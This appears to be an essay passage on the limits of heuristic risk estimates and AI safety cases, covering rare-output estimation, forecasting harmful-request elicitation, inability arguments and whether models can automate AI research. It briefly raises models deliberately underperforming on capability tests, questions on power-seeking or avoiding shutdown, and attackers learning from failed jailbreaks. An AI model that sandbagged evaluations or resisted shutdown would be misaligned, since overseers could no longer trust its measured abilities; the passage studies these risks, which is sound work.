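An estimate that treats two events as independent should be revised if someone discovers a connection between them. For example, about one number in 9.2 near 10,000 is prime, so if x and x + 2 are treated as independent, both should be prime about one time in 85. Applied to all numbers, the same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and most mathematicians believe this. But it also predicts infinitely many pairs that differ by 1, even though the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

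Christiano and colleagues also give the example of a small logic circuit with three random input bits. Its output is 1 when exactly one of two gates is on. If every step in the circuit is independent, each gate is on 3/8 of the time, and the output is 1 with probability

(3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64,

or 47%. But the gates share an input, so they are usually on or off together. Checking all eight combinations of input bits gives the true probability, 2/8.

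An estimate of this kind can be wrong because of chance or because of a connection that nobody has noticed, and the probability it gives covers only chance. Suppose an argument puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and the risk is 10% if it does, the total risk is about

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

That is a thousand times the stated risk. Once an argument gives a very small risk estimate, making the estimate smaller hardly helps, and effort is better spent looking for flaws in the argument.

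Even a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose three unknown numbers are each either +1 or −1, so the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the guess to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has moved the guess further from it. Someone who chooses which proofs to present can therefore mislead people without telling them anything false. A developer arguing that its own model is safe is in a good position to do this, even unintentionally.

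### Failures too rare to see in tests

A model that does something dangerous once in a billion requests will almost certainly pass a test of a few thousand requests, but it will fail regularly if people send it billions a day. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether ARC's approach could help. They chose single words or word fragments that small language models produce for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They found the true rates by running each model 4.3 billion times, then limited each estimation method to as much computation as 65,536 runs would take.

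One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the output likely and then corrects for having searched. The other splits the model's internal activity into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then turns 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Unlike importance sampling, though, the independence method doesn't need to find inputs that trigger the output.

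Two parts can be uncorrelated without being independent, for example if their extreme values tend to occur together. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that the independence method mostly overestimated rare outputs, whereas the search methods often found no triggering input and estimated zero. It also proposes a third method that approaches the rare event in stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing each stage. If one case in ten passes each stage, nine stages reach a probability of one in a billion.

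The new method was often more accurate than the independence method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the independence method could still score better because it tended to overestimate. An evaluator who wants to rule out a danger might therefore prefer the independence method.

In 2025, ARC made outperforming random sampling its explicit goal (*Competing with sampling*, 2025), which gives its heuristic arguments a clear test. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* derives estimates from a simple neural network's weights without running the network. Some estimates were within 30% of the true value for probabilities a hundred times smaller than sampling could estimate with similar compute. But the method works only on untrained networks, whose weights are random, and ARC expects trained networks to be much harder.

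For models already in use, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in a small test. It measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour on a single attempt. Even a query the model nearly always refuses has some small probability of working. Statistical theory suggests how the highest of these probabilities should grow as the number of queries increases.

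Suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds with probability 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁶. The exponent's magnitude has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. In the researchers' model, it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 4.5 for 10,000 and about 3.4 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 queries would succeed about once in 2,400 attempts. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

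They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, including some with only 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of those misses must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

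The same approach worked for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though Jones and colleagues caution that a model may act differently from how it answers such questions. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, while going from a thousand queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so their extrapolation doesn't account for a real attacker learning from failed attempts.

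### Arguing that a model lacks a capability

An inability safety case rests on a model's failures at proxy tasks, which are easier than the harmful plan but need the same skills. The failures are direct evidence, but concluding that the model can't carry out the plan also takes several heuristic steps. The testers must have drawn out the model's best performance, the model must have failed because it lacked the ability rather than because it was holding back, and users must not be able to supply the missing ability later with better tools.

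Even direct evidence is weaker than it looks when there are few attempts. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each of METR's two very long tasks. At 95% confidence, five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%. Testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row to show, at the same confidence, that the rate is below one in a thousand.

A developer can argue that a harmful plan is unlikely to succeed because it needs several skills at once. If it needs four and the model's success rate on each is at most 45%, the whole plan succeeds at most about 4% of the time, provided the failures are independent. But a model that is better than expected at one skill may well be better at the others. If it always succeeds or fails at all four together, the plan could succeed up to 45% of the time. Assuming independence is the same mistake as in the logic circuit, and here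 it makes the model look safer than it is.

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored so high on Anthropic's automated tests of AI research that the tests could not rule out dangerous ability. The company relied instead on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. A survey can cover skills that no test measures, but METR considered this one too small.

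### Reasoning from first principles

An inability argument applies to the model being tested. To extend it to later models, a forecaster has to predict what they will learn, and Erdil thinks present abilities are a poor guide to that. In a well-known 2013 study of automation, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every situation a computer might meet. Deep learning made that unnecessary. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a list of what AI could do, which did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

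Erdil sees the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by only 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu assumed that language models could affect about 20% of tasks and that automation would be worth the cost for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. If productivity on these rises by 17.6%, the total gain is about 0.8%, close to the published figure. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for a better version of existing chatbots, but it leaves out everything else that AI will learn to do over the ten years.

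One proposed approach starts by judging how hard each task is from how much computation the brain needs for it, how much training data exists, and how easily a developer can check success. By this reasoning, scientific work may be easier to automate than people expect, because evolution selected strongly for seeing and moving well but only weakly for doing science efficiently.

His examples show people extrapolating too cautiously, but people who reasoned from first principles have also made large errors. Moravec's forecast from brain computation was more than a decade too early. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) quotes a 1970s prediction by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Comparisons with the brain can show that a capability is possible but not when anyone will achieve it, so they are more useful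 for cautioning against ruling a capability out than for predicting when it will arrive.

Separately from Erdil, Carlini, a computer security researcher who was about to join Anthropic, criticised confidence on both sides. Physical laws explain why a hot-air balloon can't reach the Moon, and he knew of no comparable law for language models. But progress can stop without such a law. NASA's share of the US federal budget grew about fortyfold in its first seven years, then halved within another five, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. He thought AI could either surpass human experts at most intellectual work within three to five years or improve only in ordinary ways.

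He asks people who believe in a fundamental limit to say now what would change their minds. Around 2021, he expected that language models would never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. When they did, he admitted he was wrong, but he could have kept believing in a limit if he had never named one.

### When to rely on the argument

A heuristic argument is most trustworthy when it rests on a limit that applies to every possible outcome. Any way of igniting the atmosphere, for example, would have had to produce more energy than the air lost. The prediction of Bravo's yield relied instead on a list of known reactions, and the case for SIKE's security relied on a list of known attacks. Such lists can be incomplete without anyone noticing. METR's argument about code review is the first kind, because the time spent on review limits any speed-up. An argument that a model lacks a capability,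 when based on proxy tasks, is closer to the second kind.

Checks at a smaller scale show whether a mechanism works as expected, but they are much less useful for finding a new mechanism that matters only at full scale or that nobody has thought to test. Using several arguments can help with that if their errors are independent. Two arguments that each have a 10% chance of being wrong are then both wrong only 1% of the time. But if half of that 10% comes from a shared assumption, both are wrong more than 5% of the time.

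The value of hostile scrutiny depends on who the critics are and what they know. SIKE was public for years, but few people had the expertise to attack it. The bomb calculations were secret, and their critics worked for the same project. The margin also has to be wide compared with the errors a surprise could cause, which exceeded a factor of two for Bravo and a factor of a billion for SIKE.

Finally, an argument should come with an observation that would refute it early enough to act on. The ignition argument did not meet this standard, because the atmosphere catching fire would have refuted it too late. Tests on weakened ciphers can meet it, since a successful attack on eight or nine rounds of AES-128 would give users some warning before anyone broke all ten.

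The table applies the first five conditions to claims from this section.

| Claim | Mechanism | Smaller checks | Independent arguments | Hostile scrutiny | Wide margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π(x) first overtakes li(x) near 10³¹⁶ | Yes | Yes | Few | Yes | No | Open |
| A bomb won't ignite the atmosphere | Yes | Few | Few | Limited | Yes, for early bombs | Correct |
| Bravo will yield about 6 megatons | Incomplete | Not for lithium-7 | Few | Limited | No | 15 megatons |
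| AES-128 has no practical shortcut | Partly | Yes | Several kinds of attack | Extensive | Yes | Correct so far |
| SIKE is about as hard to break as AES-128 | Partly | Yes | Few | Some | Apparently | Broken in an hour |

SIKE arguably met more of the conditions than the ignition argument did, but it still failed. The five famous cases suggest that a wide margin means little if it accounts only for known dangers, though they can't show how much weight each condition deserves.

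### Can a model automate AI research yet?

METR's argument about review time can't show that no current model can carry out AI research without people, because full automation involves no human review. That claim is true only if models can't do some necessary part of the work. Designing useful evaluations may be such a part, since METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. But nobody knows why models lack this kind of judgement or what training would give it to them, so we can't tell whether this weakness is a firm limit.

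The smaller checks are more convincing. OpenAI's agents still fail most research tasks lasting four to eight hours, and the best models made little progress in the NanoGPT contest. These results are fairly independent because they come from different organisations and involve different kinds of work. But both depend on the assumption that the models were trying and that the testers knew how to get the best out of them.

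Scrutiny is still weak because a rival laboratory or an unsympathetic expert would have little to examine. Outsiders can't read most of the evidence that METR found informative at Anthropic, and OpenAI measured its own agents.

The margin looks wide today but is shrinking quickly. OpenAI's success rate on the four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, a gain of 1.28 in log-odds over seven months. At that rate, it would reach 90% about 15 months later. This estimate is rough because the mix of tasks may have changed, and even 90% on these tasks would not be full automation. Still, it suggests that an all-clear based on these failures should last for months, not years. METR limited its projection to six months for the same reason.

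For current models, the claim is well supported, mostly by direct evidence. The heuristic part is the assumption that the next models will have the same weaknesses, and a developer who relies on that assumption should say in advance what would refute it. The developer could promise to withdraw the claim if METR's staff chose to use an evaluation that a model had designed, or if agents passed half of the four- to eight-hour tasks. If the recent trend continues, agents would pass half of those tasks about three and a half months after October, roughly a year before their success rate reached 90%.
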